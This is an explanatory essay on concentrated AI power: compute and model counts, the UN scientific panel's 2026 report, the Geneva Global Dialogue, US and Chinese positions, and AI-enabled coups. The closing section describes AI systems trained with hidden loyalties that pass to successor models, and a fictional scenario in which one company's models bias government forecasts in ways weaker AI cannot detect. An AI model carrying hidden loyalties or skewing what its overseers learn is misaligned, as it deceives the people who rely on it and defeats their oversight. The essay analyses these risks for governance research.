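# Is Concentrated AI Power a Catastrophic Risk? The Case for Spreading Capability and Oversight, and the Case for Few Developers

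## What the argument says, and the case it opposes

A frontier developer is an organisation that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability of the day. Few organisations can do this, and nearly all of them are companies in the United States or China. These companies hold both the most capable models and the means to make the next ones, a condition called capability concentration. People who work on AI governance, meaning the laws, treaties and institutions that societies use to steer the technology, disagree about whether having so few developers is itself a danger or a protection against other dangers.

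Those who see a danger tend to favour inclusion-first governance, the view that every country should have both a seat and real capacity in AI governance before or alongside any restriction on AI. In Devex's *Mind the AI gap*, Claire Melamed of the United Nations Foundation argues for the seat. Over 100 countries have no place at the G7 and G20 summits where governments discuss AI, and she wants the UN to lead because it is the only forum where all governments can take part. The United Nations' *AI explained*, a guide for the general public, emphasises capacity, meaning the infrastructure, training and institutions that would let countries govern and deploy AI "on their own terms".

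The opposing few-developers view holds that a small number of frontier developers is safer because they are easier to coordinate, verify and stop. Its adherents are often the people most worried about catastrophic risk, which here means a chance of harm on the scale of a million deaths or more, or of lasting loss of self-government. Some of their critics also see its appeal. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026), who co-founded the software companies Databricks and Perplexity, grants that anyone who takes AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, as he does, can find it reasonable to centralise access, but he thinks doing so is a mistake.

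The dispute centres on compute and oversight, both of which a country might have or lack. Compute is the specialised chips and data centres that developers use to train and run AI models. Oversight is the power to inspect, question, change or stop what a developer does.

### How few there are

The UN's *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) contains the most quoted figures. In 2025, 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters was in the United States, 15% was in China and 10% was elsewhere. US institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions produced 35, and institutions in the rest of the world produced 13. Private firms produced 91% of these models.

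The compute figure covers only known large clusters, not all the computing power in the world, a difference some journalists missed. The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act* reported it as "around 75% of global AI computing capacity", although the same article quotes the panel's exact sentence further down. The percentages come from Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), who compiled a list of large systems from company announcements, public rankings and web searches for *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, and calculated the national shares from 470 of them. They estimate that their list captures 10–20% of existing capacity as of March 2025. They believe the split between countries is broadly representative, but warn that it could change dramatically. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters*, the public version of the list, now carries a notice that the dataset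 is deprecated.

Pilz and colleagues point out that a cluster's location also doesn't determine who uses it, since customers abroad can rent many of these machines through cloud services. The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026) describes the United States as having "control" of three-quarters of the power behind the leading supercomputers, which goes beyond what anyone measured. Location does matter for some purposes, because a government can send inspectors to a building on its own soil or order its owner to switch it off.

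The count of models should be read with similar caution. Researchers at Epoch AI choose the notable models by hand, for technical advance, historical significance or frequent citation, and *Research and Development* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's yearly AI Index, warns against treating the selection as a census. The list also keeps growing. A February 2026 snapshot had 50 American and 30 Chinese models for 2025, and the later web edition has 59 and 35, though the ratio between the two countries hardly changed. "Notable" is also a broader category than "frontier", and most of the organisations on the list do not work at the frontier. In the February snapshot, OpenAI had 19 of the 95 models, Google 12 and Alibaba 11.

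Price explains much of this. The leading system of March 2025, the Colossus cluster of Elon Musk's company xAI, had about $7 billion of hardware, and Pilz and colleagues found that the hardware cost of the leading system had roughly doubled every year. If that trend continues, the leading system of 2030 would cost $200 billion. Companies can raise such sums more readily than universities or ministries, and their share of the computing power in the dataset rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025. The essay *All Watched Over* (2026) traces the same tendency to scaling laws, the regular improvement of models as developers add compute and data, and raises the concern that concentrated power could be the "default path". If so, there could be few developers even without a policy to limit their number. The high price of entry helps those who favor few developers, and advocates of inclusion have to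 overcome it.

### Unjust, or catastrophic

None of these figures describes a catastrophe, and much of the criticism of concentration is about other harms. The AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* objects that large technology firms reshape markets and institutions without being accountable to the public. The subtitle of Gruver-Barr and LaForge's *Minding the AI Power Gap* (2023) includes the phrase "the urgency of equality". Developers build and test their models for only a small fraction of the more than 7,000 languages in use.

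The distribution of AI's benefits could be gravely unjust without being catastrophic. Suppose two countries collect nearly all the profits of AI and speakers of most languages get a poor service, but every state goes on governing itself in peace. Equal access could also be extremely dangerous, as it would be if everyone on earth had a model that could design a pandemic. Someone who calls concentration a catastrophic risk therefore has to show how an unequal share could lead to mass death or the end of self-government.

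### The case against concentration

In its strongest form the argument supplies three such chains and adds a claim about the remedy.

1. Power seizure: a person or small group takes control of a state, or of several, without legitimate authority. Usurpers have always needed soldiers and officials who might refuse to obey, and a group with far better AI than anyone else could do without many of them.
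2. Uncorrected error: a frontier developer misjudges the safety of its model, no outsider can see the mistake or compel a correction, and the same flaw spreads to every country that relies on the model.
3. Coercion and conflict: a state that depends on foreign AI must give way to its supplier or lose the service, and a state that fears permanent inferiority may attack or sabotage the leader while it still can.
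4. Bringing more countries into building and overseeing AI makes these outcomes less likely, by more than it adds in new dangers.

Uncorrected error has the most evidence behind it today. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that frontier developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the results developers choose to share. Outside researchers have little to examine because developers released 80 of the 95 notable models in Stanford HAI's February snapshot without their training code. Konwinski writes that "Safety is error correction" and cites medicine and aviation, where practitioners improved because they could openly challenge one another's assumptions.

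Konwinski's own example is less one-sided than he suggests. In June 2026 researchers criticized Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, for a policy that could silently degrade a model's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing system with it, and the company reversed course. Konwinski fairly complains that Anthropic assumed the decision was its own to make. Still, outsiders without any formal power got the decision changed because they had found out about it. They could not do the same about a flaw that arises in training and that only the developer's staff are in a position to notice.

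Coercion takes more steps to become catastrophic. A government can badly damage a dependent country's economy by withdrawing computing power, but a million deaths would require a war, or a dependence so deep that hospitals and power grids fail when the service stops. The more likely catastrophe is a lasting loss of self-government, in which a country remains formally independent and holds elections while a foreign supplier limits what it may decide. Power seizure is the most direct of these paths to catastrophe, but it has the least precedent because no group has yet had AI that could replace an army or a civil service.

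### The case for few developers

The opposing argument has the same shape.

1. Misuse: the more people and organisations hold a dangerous model, the likelier it is that one of them uses it for mass harm.
2. Racing: a developer that expects a rival to overtake it has a reason to shorten its safety testing, and more rivals can sharpen that reason, until all of them cut corners although each would prefer that everyone went slowly.
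3. Agreements too wide to verify: a promise to limit AI is worth little without verification, which means checking that the parties do what they promised without relying on their word, and checking gets harder as the number of developers grows.
4. Governments can watch a few developers closely enough to contain the dangers of having only a few.

Simple arithmetic supports the premise about misuse. Suppose each holder of a model independently had a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe with it in a given year. With 5 holders, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99⁵, a little under 5%. With 100 holders, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 63%. The 1% is invented, and real holders differ. A government laboratory with good security adds less risk than an anonymous stranger. But the total risk still rises with the number of holders, as long as each new holder adds some risk and does nothing to protect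 against the others.

The two arguments conflict over that last condition. One malicious holder of a capable model is enough to cause a pandemic, even if every other holder behaves well. A power seizure may be different, because a group that tries to take over a state with the help of AI has a much harder time if its opponents have AI of similar quality. More holders could therefore lead to more attempts but a smaller share that succeed. How many developers there should be depends on which harm one fears most, and on whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same model.

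An agreement among AI developers is easier to verify when there are few of them. If every developer wants to check every other, 4 developers make 6 pairs and 20 make 190. A shared inspectorate would reduce the work to one set of visits per developer, though a single undeclared site could still defeat the agreement. A government can also halt a dangerous training run more easily when there are few developers, because it can call the heads of five companies but can't reach everyone who has downloaded a model.

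The weakest part of the case for few developers is the claim that governments can supervise them, because close supervision of frontier developers hardly exists yet. The argument about misuse does not entirely favour closed, centralised models either. The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI rates their developers' ability to prevent misuse as the greatest available but "currently insufficient". Limiting the number of developers lowers some risks, but this does not show that the remaining risks are under control.

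### Who builds, and who oversees

Both arguments, as they stand, conflate two kinds of spreading. Konwinski's list of what is at issue includes both "Who gets to build?" and "Who gets to decide?", and a person can answer "few" or "many" to each independently, which gives four combinations.

| | Few overseers | Many overseers |
|---|---|---|
| Few builders | Frontier companies that set their own safety thresholds | Large airliners, which two companies dominate and national authorities everywhere may ground |
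| Many builders | Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify | Konwinski's proposed research commons |

Frontier AI in 2026 belongs mostly in the top left-hand cell. Developers decide for themselves what level of risk would make them hold back a model, and no outside body verifies that threshold. Governments have begun to discuss AI in groups of very different sizes. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) recounts that, within about six weeks in the summer of 2026, G7 leaders received the heads of frontier companies at Évian and the UN convened all 193 member states in Geneva. Taking part in these talks lets governments be heard but doesn't give them the power to inspect or stop anything.

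Aviation illustrates the stronger version. Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners, but each country decides whether an aircraft may use its airspace, so countries can exercise independent oversight without adding manufacturers. After the second crash of a Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, the Chinese regulator grounded the type two days before the American regulator did.

Open-weight models are the opposite case, with capability spread widely but little oversight. Once others have the model, its builder cannot monitor how they use or alter it, and hardly anyone else can either. Konwinski's commons would have both many builders and many critics. Scientists from universities, companies and public bodies would share frontier-scale compute and examine one another's work. He concedes that the commons could not match the budgets of the largest private laboratories, so it might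 increase the number of competent critics sooner than the number of frontier developers.

Once the two questions are separated, several of the premises no longer conflict. The risks of misuse and racing come from the number of developers, and a government that joins an inspection board doesn't acquire a model or enter a race. Whether errors go uncorrected depends on how many competent people can look for them and whether anyone has to listen to those people. It is therefore consistent to want few frontier developers and many overseers, and someone persuaded by both lists of dangers has good reason to start from that position.

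That position has its own difficulties. Serious inspection requires access to a model's internals. One method that the panel describes trains a second program to judge from a model's internal activity whether the model is being honest, and outsiders can check such a tool on a closed model only if the developer gives them access to that activity. Each organisation with such access is another place from which a thief might copy the model, so widening oversight can also spread capability. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model, and a seat on the board is of little use to a government with no engineers to send. A large board may be slow, or a member may block a stop order for its own reasons.

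Oversight protects least against coercion. A country may inspect a foreign model thoroughly and still have nothing to run if the supplier withdraws it. Spreading only the use of AI doesn't help much either. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, accuses the UN of deepening the concentration its scientists warn about, and a country that builds its public services on foreign models gains access but loses practical control. To be free of the threat, it would need some capability of its own or a reliable share in someone else's. The danger of a power seizure also partly supports spreading capability, because foreign inspectors may detect a plot but lack the means to resist it. An advocate of more builders therefore has to rely on these two dangers more than on uncorrected error.

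## The UN scientific panel's warning and the Geneva dialogue of July 2026

The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has made the fullest official case against concentration. The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025, in the same resolution that founded the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly conference, and appointed its 40 members the following February. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, co-chair it. The panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, five days before governments met in Geneva for the first Dialogue. In this inclusion-first approach to governance, scientists from every region establish the facts, and all governments can then discuss what to do about them.

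The panel's mandate bars it from prescribing policy. At the United Nations briefing on the day the report came out, a reporter asked why the panel had not said whether an international body should examine new models before developers release them. Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the panel's role, and later said that recommendations would politicise the evidence. Ressa thought this restraint made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. She said the prescribing would happen the following week in Geneva.

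The members wrote the report in about a month and a half, and Ressa described it as the minimum they all agree on. The disclaimer at the front is more cautious, stating that the members broadly agree but that nobody has to endorse every point. A claim's inclusion therefore shows that experts from 37 countries could accept it, but readers need to check the references to see how good the evidence is.

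### From concentration to "authoritarian capture"

The panel uses the word "catastrophic" in its executive summary for misuse by malicious people and for AI systems that escape human control. It warns that capabilities in the hands of a few firms and countries "could enable authoritarian capture and undermine democratic accountability", but does not call this danger catastrophic there. The panel does not say how likely such capture is or whether it would last long enough to count as a catastrophe.

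It also leaves open who would capture whom. A government might take over its country's AI companies and turn their models on its opponents, or the owners of those companies might gain a hold over the government. The distinction matters because companies' ability to refuse the state protects against the first danger but weakens the state's ability to overrule them, which protects against the second.

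The panel's argument starts with the market, where the evidence is good. Besides the figures for compute and notable models, the panel cites an OECD competition study that found a single provider has 80% or more of the world market at several steps of the AI supply chain. The panel infers from the dominance of private firms that many decisions about safeguards, access and release "sit inside private firms". The inference is sound, and the published risk policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind support it.

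Developers' control over their own safety tests also supports the claim about weakened accountability, but it is evidence about secrecy more than about the number of developers. Fifty developers who kept their test results to themselves would be no more accountable than five. Having few developers makes the problem worse mainly because fewer people outside the companies have the experience to recognise a bad test, and because a customer who distrusts one developer has few alternatives.

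The last step, from unaccountable firms to authoritarian rule, is the weakest. In its chapter on human rights, the panel states that the concentration of computing and data creates "a risk for authoritarianism". It cites a 2026 paper on "technofascism" by the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, who is a member of the panel, and *Technofeudalism*, a 2024 book by the economist Yanis Varoufakis. Both are works of political argument and offer few measurements or cases to support the step.

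Most of the panel's measurements of political harm concern tools that are already widespread. Researchers identified 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024. Other researchers raised a model's persuasiveness by up to 51% through additional training, and found that people could tune small open models to persuade as well as frontier ones. If virtually anyone can run such a campaign, as the panel concludes, breaking up the frontier developers would not prevent it. A study of 37 countries found that language models rate a country more favourably when its government controls the media tightly. Authoritarian governments gain this real advantage by shaping the text on which developers train, without owning a frontier model.

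At the briefing, Bengio gave a better version of the missing step, in which the danger depends on whether AI capabilities keep growing. If they level off soon, he said, countries across the world will reach the same plateau and the concentration of power will matter less. If they keep growing exponentially, the gap between those who have the best models and those who don't will probably widen, and the resulting economic power, military power and influence over opinion could become "a tool of domination". There is evidence of such growth. For example, the panel cites a finding that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. But to dominate, the leader must also stay ahead long enough to use its advantage, and it may never have the chance if rivals can copy each advance within a few months.

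Part of the gap in the argument comes from the panel's mandate, which the resolution limits to the non-military domain. The panel therefore could not examine how AI might replace soldiers or give one state a decisive advantage over another. Those are the most direct ways a lead in AI could end a country's self-government.

### What most states cannot inspect

The panel says that compute, data and the expertise to evaluate models are mostly where developers build AI, so most UN members rely on systems they cannot "build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local context".

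The figures clearly show that few countries can build such systems. The evidence on adaptation is also strong, and some of it is alarming. In Tigrinya, a language with seven to nine million speakers in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. An Eritrean clinic that receives such a translation has no obvious way to make a foreign developer fix it.

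Rich countries also have trouble inspecting AI models. Brookings describes a US executive order of June 2026 under which developers may voluntarily give the federal government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. The order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under agreements with five developers. American officials see more than Eritrean officials do and have legal authority over companies on US territory, but like everyone else, they depend on developers' consent for access to unreleased models.

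The countries described as dependent also differ in how much they use AI. The panel reports that AI adoption in the global South, the UN's term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, lags far behind that in the rest of the world. Many of the countries that cannot inspect foreign models therefore do not yet rely on them for much. Their dependence will deepen as their hospitals, schools and ministries adopt AI, but the panel hopes that this adoption will also bring them the technology's benefits.

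The panel makes the large concession, in a subordinate clause and without a reference, that national security considerations "will likely restrict access to the most powerful models". It had a recent example in Anthropic's Mythos model, which found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, and which the company released only to selected organisations. The panel then mentions wider access to compute, support for regional development and investment in more languages as remedies. It says these would reduce dependence and weaken the threat of withdrawing compute from a country.

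That is plausible as far as coercion goes. A country with a modest data centre and its own mediocre model can keep essential services running after a supplier cuts it off. But if authoritarian capture comes from a few people having much stronger AI than everyone else, a larger supply of weaker AI will not prevent it. The panel's version of inclusion leaves the strongest AI with roughly the same few developers, so on this point the panel expects something close to what the few-developers view recommends.

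### Where the 118 countries come from

The panel takes the UN's central role as its premise, citing *Governing AI for Humanity*. A group of advisers to UN Secretary-General António Guterres published that report in September 2024, after an interim version in 2023. The group examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN, such as the OECD's principles and a statement by G7 ministers. The seven G7 countries had joined all of them, while 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had joined none.

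The advisers proposed a scientific panel, a policy dialogue and a global fund for AI. They did not propose an agency with powers to verify and enforce, though they thought one might become necessary if the risks grew more serious. Governments took up the panel and the dialogue the same month in the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on technology. McNeil points out that the compact largely omits the advisers' warnings about the power of a few corporations.

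The panel now uses the number to make a broader claim than the original count supports. It credits the number to a 2025 report by the UN's trade and development agency and describes the 118 countries as "not engaged in major AI governance discussions". But a country can stay out of all seven initiatives and still regulate AI at home or discuss it in UN agencies. The count is also a poor measure of power over developers. Japan and Canada belong to all seven initiatives, yet none of the seven gives either country a right to inspect a model in California. The 118 countries have mainly missed the chance to help write principles, which has some value because later laws and technical standards often borrow from them.

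### Two days in Geneva

The Dialogue on 6 and 7 July was open to every UN member, and the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page records delegations from 163 countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and over 4,200 participants. By either count of countries, many governments from the group of 118 must have attended.

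In the six months before the dialogue, the organisers collected over 1,500 written submissions. Brookings reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most of the other groups ranked safety first. This gives some reason to doubt that wider participation will produce stricter supervision of frontier developers. The newly included governments mostly asked for compute, skills and investment. Some of that would help them supervise developers, but much of what a ministry would call capacity is unrelated to inspecting models.

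The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia chaired the meeting and afterwards published a summary. In the version given by UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, they saw governments and other participants converging on four points:

- AI holds great promise if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity, not access alone.
- Divides in computing power, data, skills and institutions shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
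- Developers and governments must respect human rights throughout the life of an AI system, and above all protect children from harm.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN, with its universal membership, offers a distinctive place to convene them.

These points do not include the panel's warning about authoritarian capture or any proposal to inspect a frontier developer. They present the unequal distribution of AI as a divide to close with investment. That is easier for 163 delegations to agree on than an accusation against the two countries and handful of companies on the other side of the divide.

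The Dialogue had no authority to order an inspection in any case, or to prescribe anything, although Ressa had said that the prescribing would happen in Geneva. Digital Watch's *Launch of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2025) explains that the General Assembly gave it the task of facilitating discussion and that it meets for at most two days a year. In January 2026, NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) cautioned against letting the first session become "two days of scripted national statements". In a discussion at Brookings afterwards, some participants saw the event as the first real opportunity for governments of the global South to shape the direction of AI governance, while others found the talk abstract.

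### What a seat allows

If Kenya's delegation suspected a new frontier model of concealing a dangerous ability, it could raise the matter before the other delegations and the companies present, and embarrassment sometimes gets a developer to act. It could also ask the scientific panel to investigate, since the panel has offered to take on tasks set by member states. But the panel has no right of access to the model and would have to rely on what the developer and independent researchers had published. If the developer declined to answer, the procedure would end there. A seat in the Dialogue therefore gives a country the power to question developers, but no power to inspect a model, and no way to change or stop one except by persuading someone who can.

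A defender of the Dialogue could reply that countries have another source of power, their markets, and that the meeting helps them use it together. The European Union will require any company that sells high-risk AI systems in its market, wherever it is based, to report serious incidents, although it has delayed its rules for such systems by 16 months. Small countries cannot make such demands alone. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) proposes that coalitions of willing states agree on common tests and incident-reporting rules, so that a developer faces one set of requirements instead of dozens. Costa Rica suggested in Geneva that countries could have a minimal version by 2027, with shared terminology and comparable classes of risk.

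This is the most promising way for countries with a seat in the talks to gain a real check on developers, and it needs no permission from Washington or Beijing. But a country can refuse only what someone is trying to sell it. Bengio told reporters that companies write the code for their next generation of models using internal versions that outsiders don't have. A coalition of buyers has no leverage over a model that never leaves the company, and a developer that expected to gain decisive power from such a model would hardly worry about losing sales abroad.

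### Does wider use deepen dependence?

McNeil argues that the UN's aim of spreading AI quickly for the sake of health, education and growth is incompatible with its aim of reducing the power of a few companies. Quick adoption gives those companies more customers. In his example, a country can have domestic firms build data centres on its own soil and still use NVIDIA chips, Microsoft and Amazon cloud services and OpenAI models. He expects the Global Fund on AI that Guterres has proposed to create the same dependence. If the dominant companies contribute compute, models and training to the fund, the countries it helps will learn to rely on what those companies provide.

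The panel partly answers this, because it warns of the trap itself. It also suggests that coalitions of countries could pool compute, energy and talent to develop their own AI. McNeil quotes both passages and replies that the panel recommends no reform that would redistribute control. That is true, but the panel's mandate forbids it to make recommendations, and McNeil accepts that the UN has no power to impose such reforms.

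His argument is stronger against rented services, which a supplier can end at short notice, than against equipment that a country owns. A ministry that runs a copy of a model in its own data centre still depends on foreign companies for replacement chips and better models, but losing a supplier would affect it over years instead of overnight, giving it time to look for another. The Global Fund could therefore reduce the danger of coercion by paying for assets that recipients keep, or increase it by handing out credits for foreign cloud services. McNeil is right that nothing in the panel's report ensures the better outcome.

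### Washington, Beijing and the limits of the UN

Chatham House concludes that the UN process cannot impose binding constraints on the United States or China. A further objection is that neither country has a reason to accept limits from states that have no frontier developers to restrain in return. Because frontier development is concentrated in these two countries, only they need to sign the most important agreement.

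The reply is that a leading power can have its own reasons for restraint, such as fear of an accident or of its rival. The two governments did agree on talks about AI in September 2026, but they did so outside the Dialogue, and the participants in the Brookings discussion doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the two cooperated on specific issues. The objection does not settle whether other countries should have a say in what the two agree. Those countries have an obvious interest, since a pandemic or a runaway AI system would affect them too.

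Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. When the General Assembly appointed the scientific panel in February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against it, and the American delegate called the panel an overreach of the UN's mandate. The United States still attended the Geneva dialogue at working level, where a White House adviser spoke about AI adoption, economic growth and uses of the technology that preserve liberty.

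A serious argument for the American position is that many UN members are dictatorships, and a global regulator would give them a say over research in democracies, perhaps even over the tools that the dictatorships' opponents use. Authoritarians can take control of an overseer as well as a developer. The argument is premature as a criticism of the Dialogue, which is a conference without powers, but it does apply to the stronger agency that the UN's advisers thought might one day become necessary. Supporters of such an agency would have to explain how its members would keep one another from abusing it.

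The United States instead offers other countries partnership on its own terms. At a summit in Washington in June 2026, 34 other countries signed a US statement in favour of a pro-growth approach to AI. Pax Silica, a US-led group on chip and mineral supply, grew to 24 signatories. Participants in the Brookings discussion said that many of the signatories want assurances that they will keep their access to American frontier models.

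China presents itself as the champion of wider access, in contrast to an exclusive Western club. It offers to help other countries build AI capability at home and close what it calls the "intelligence gap". In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang had proposed a year earlier. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. The Brookings participants were sceptical, noting that no Western countries and few African ones had signed. They described the organisation as more about optics than clear commitments, and thought Chinese companies had done more than Chinese diplomats to build other countries' capacity, by releasing open-weight models.

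China gains a good deal from this policy whether or not it is sincere. Its companies win users in countries where American models are expensive or hard to obtain, and every such user makes American restrictions less effective. Its diplomats win supporters for rules written in a forum that China hosts. Recipients also gain, because a country with two possible suppliers is harder to coerce than a country with one. But the Chinese offer concerns capability and gives foreign governments no right to inspect Chinese developers, just as Pax Silica gives them no right to inspect OpenAI.

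Some of the expertise for joint oversight is developing outside both governments' diplomacy. In November 2026, a mostly Chinese group led by Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of frontier AI (*Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, 2026). Most had adequate institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and at verifying compliance. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The group wants countries to make their evaluations comparable and to share testing tools with those that lack them. Its findings suggest that even governments with an AI ministry or agency would often struggle to use a right of inspection if they had one.

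The next Dialogue takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly named the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of the Republic of Korea to chair it. The session will coincide with a review of the Global Digital Compact and is the last the Dialogue has a mandate to hold. The scientific panel has a three-year term, so unless the General Assembly extends the Dialogue, the panel may still be publishing findings after the forum meant to act on them has ended.

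## How a small group could use AI to seize power

Researchers outside the UN have explained in more detail than its panel could how a few people might use AI to take control of a state. As early as 2014, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* judged that a small group using AI to gain power over everyone else was a likelier threat than the Hollywood story of machines against humanity. The most developed account is now *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote for the research organisation Forethought. Hadshar also wrote 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, a guide for people choosing a career, which treats a coup as one of several routes to rule by a very small group.

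### Why usurpers need other people

A general who plans a coup needs officers to pass on his orders and soldiers to carry them out. Once in power, he needs tax collectors, police and engineers, and any of them may refuse, stall or inform on him. Stead and Hobbs point out in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that even a secure dictator depends on a coalition of military, intelligence and civilian chiefs who could remove him. Large projects of any kind also need many people's cooperation. 80,000 Hours notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million, all of whom must find the work at least tolerable.

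A coup can nevertheless have very few active participants. In 1967, 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, and 10 soldiers carried out the Ghanaian coup of 1981. Such small forces win when the rest of the army stays in barracks because soldiers fear bloodshed or cannot tell who is winning. A usurper therefore mainly needs thousands of other people to stand aside, which they almost never do in mature democracies.

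Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three developments that could free a plotter from this dependence: AI workers openly loyal to one leader, AI systems with hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest systems. "Loyalty" here means only that someone trained a system to put one person's interests ahead of the law or its other users.

A head of state could openly commission military AI that obeys him personally, and officials could approve the design because it looks like an ordinary chain of command. If he later gave an unlawful order, there would be no officer left in the chain to refuse it.

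An AI system with a hidden loyalty appears to work normally but favours someone without its owners' knowledge, such as an executive at the company that built it or a foreign government. If AI systems help to build their successors, the loyalty could pass from one generation to the next and reach systems used by the army years after someone introduced it. Researchers have already trained models with hidden objectives, but 80,000 Hours describes these as very basic and easy to detect. It is unclear whether detection will stay easy. Testers can observe a system in many situations, study its internal workings and search its training data for traces of a hidden loyalty, but they can do little if the developer refuses them access or if their own AI is much weaker than the system being tested.

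A plotter with a large lead in cyberattack capabilities might not need loyal systems at all, since he could disable an army's AI or turn it against its owners. But all these versions of a military coup depend on armed forces handing over much of their fighting to machines. Participants on the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 30% chance that some G20 country would field a lethal weapon system with no human in the loop by 2030, though one such weapon is a long way from an automated army. The more serious possibility is that rivalry between great powers leads them to automate their forces faster than they can test the systems.

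Exclusive access matters because courts, the opposition and rival companies could otherwise use comparable AI to detect the plot and defend themselves. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that a company could acquire abilities in intelligence analysis and cyberwarfare that only states used to have, without the checks that democracies place on their agencies.

In the most extreme version, the advantage is so great that its holder can persuade others to give up power or secretly build an army. 80,000 Hours admits that this sounds like science fiction. It would probably require an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI research, which produces better AI systems, and the leader pulls rapidly ahead of everyone else. In a survey of researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals, the median respondent gave a 20% chance of explosive progress within two years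 of human-level machine intelligence.

Even the strongest government today makes only some of the world's important decisions, so seizing one country would not normally give a group control of the world. 80,000 Hours worries that the United States or China could be an exception if it were seized while leading in AI, because the new rulers might be able to turn a national coup into world dominance.

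### A scenario from 2029 to 2035

80,000 Hours illustrates the danger with an invented story that it calls very stylised. The story is useful mainly because readers can check the assumptions each stage depends on.

In a fictional scenario set in 2029, an American company called Apex AI builds a system that does AI research as well as human scientists do. Its competitors, some of them Chinese, reach the same point within months. The US government fears that China's industrial base will let China overtake the United States, so Washington merges all American AI development into a classified programme, Project Fortress, under a council of officials and company executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

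This stage assumes that automated research speeds up further research, that the US government responds to a race by merging the competitors, and that nobody insists on a second supplier. The last assumption matters more than it seems to, because three votes out of nine cannot carry a decision, but the supplier of the advisers can influence all nine members. Apex's technical lead is only a few months at this point, so most of the concentration comes from the government's decision to merge the companies. Anyone who favours few developers has to consider this, since merging competitors is an obvious way to end a race.

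By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue and unemployment is rising. The council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers, while the public uses limited versions of the same technology. The president wants to block a merger between Apex and its rival Paradox AI, which would give one owner 60% of the compute behind American AI. He drops the plan because the council's economic models predict that blocking the merger would lead to collapse and a Chinese victory. Those models run on Apex's technology and are biased towards the company in ways that weaker AI cannot detect.

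This part of the story requires automation to spread through the economy in about three years. The surveyed researchers were much more cautious. Their combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and a 50% chance of having taken over all human occupations by 2116. The story requires enough automation to replace most of the tax base, though not full automation. It also requires that nobody with a comparable model wants to expose the bias. Paradox could probably check Apex's forecasts, but it is a party to the merger. One more independent American developer, or a Congress with its own access to the best models, might end the story here.

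By 2035 the American economy has tripled while other nations have stagnated. If the growth began in 2029, that is about 20% a year. A country that started with a quarter of world output would now have half. AI systems from Apex and Paradox draft most of the council's proposals, evaluate the options and filter what its members learn. The executives could seize the council openly and dictate terms to other countries, but they don't need to.

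This last stage assumes that shortages of factories, electricity and materials do not slow growth, and that foreign governments neither catch up nor retaliate. The second assumption is the least explained in the story. Chinese developers were only months behind in 2029, and China had the industrial base that frightened Washington, yet by 2035 it has fallen far behind. If China had kept pace, the executives might still control the United States, but they could not dictate to everyone else. The story as a whole is less probable than any one of its assumptions, but it is only one of many routes to a similar outcome.

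### Losing influence without a plot

Most people could lose power even if nobody sets out to take it. Democratic governments serve their citizens partly out of principle and partly because healthy, educated citizens produce more, pay more tax and are less likely to rebel. 80,000 Hours estimates that the world spends roughly $50 trillion a year on human labour, about half of global output. If AI did most of that work, much of the money would go to its owners instead, and governments would come to rely on AI companies for their revenue. Elections would continue, but officials would have more to lose by displeasing one of these companies than by displeasing voters.

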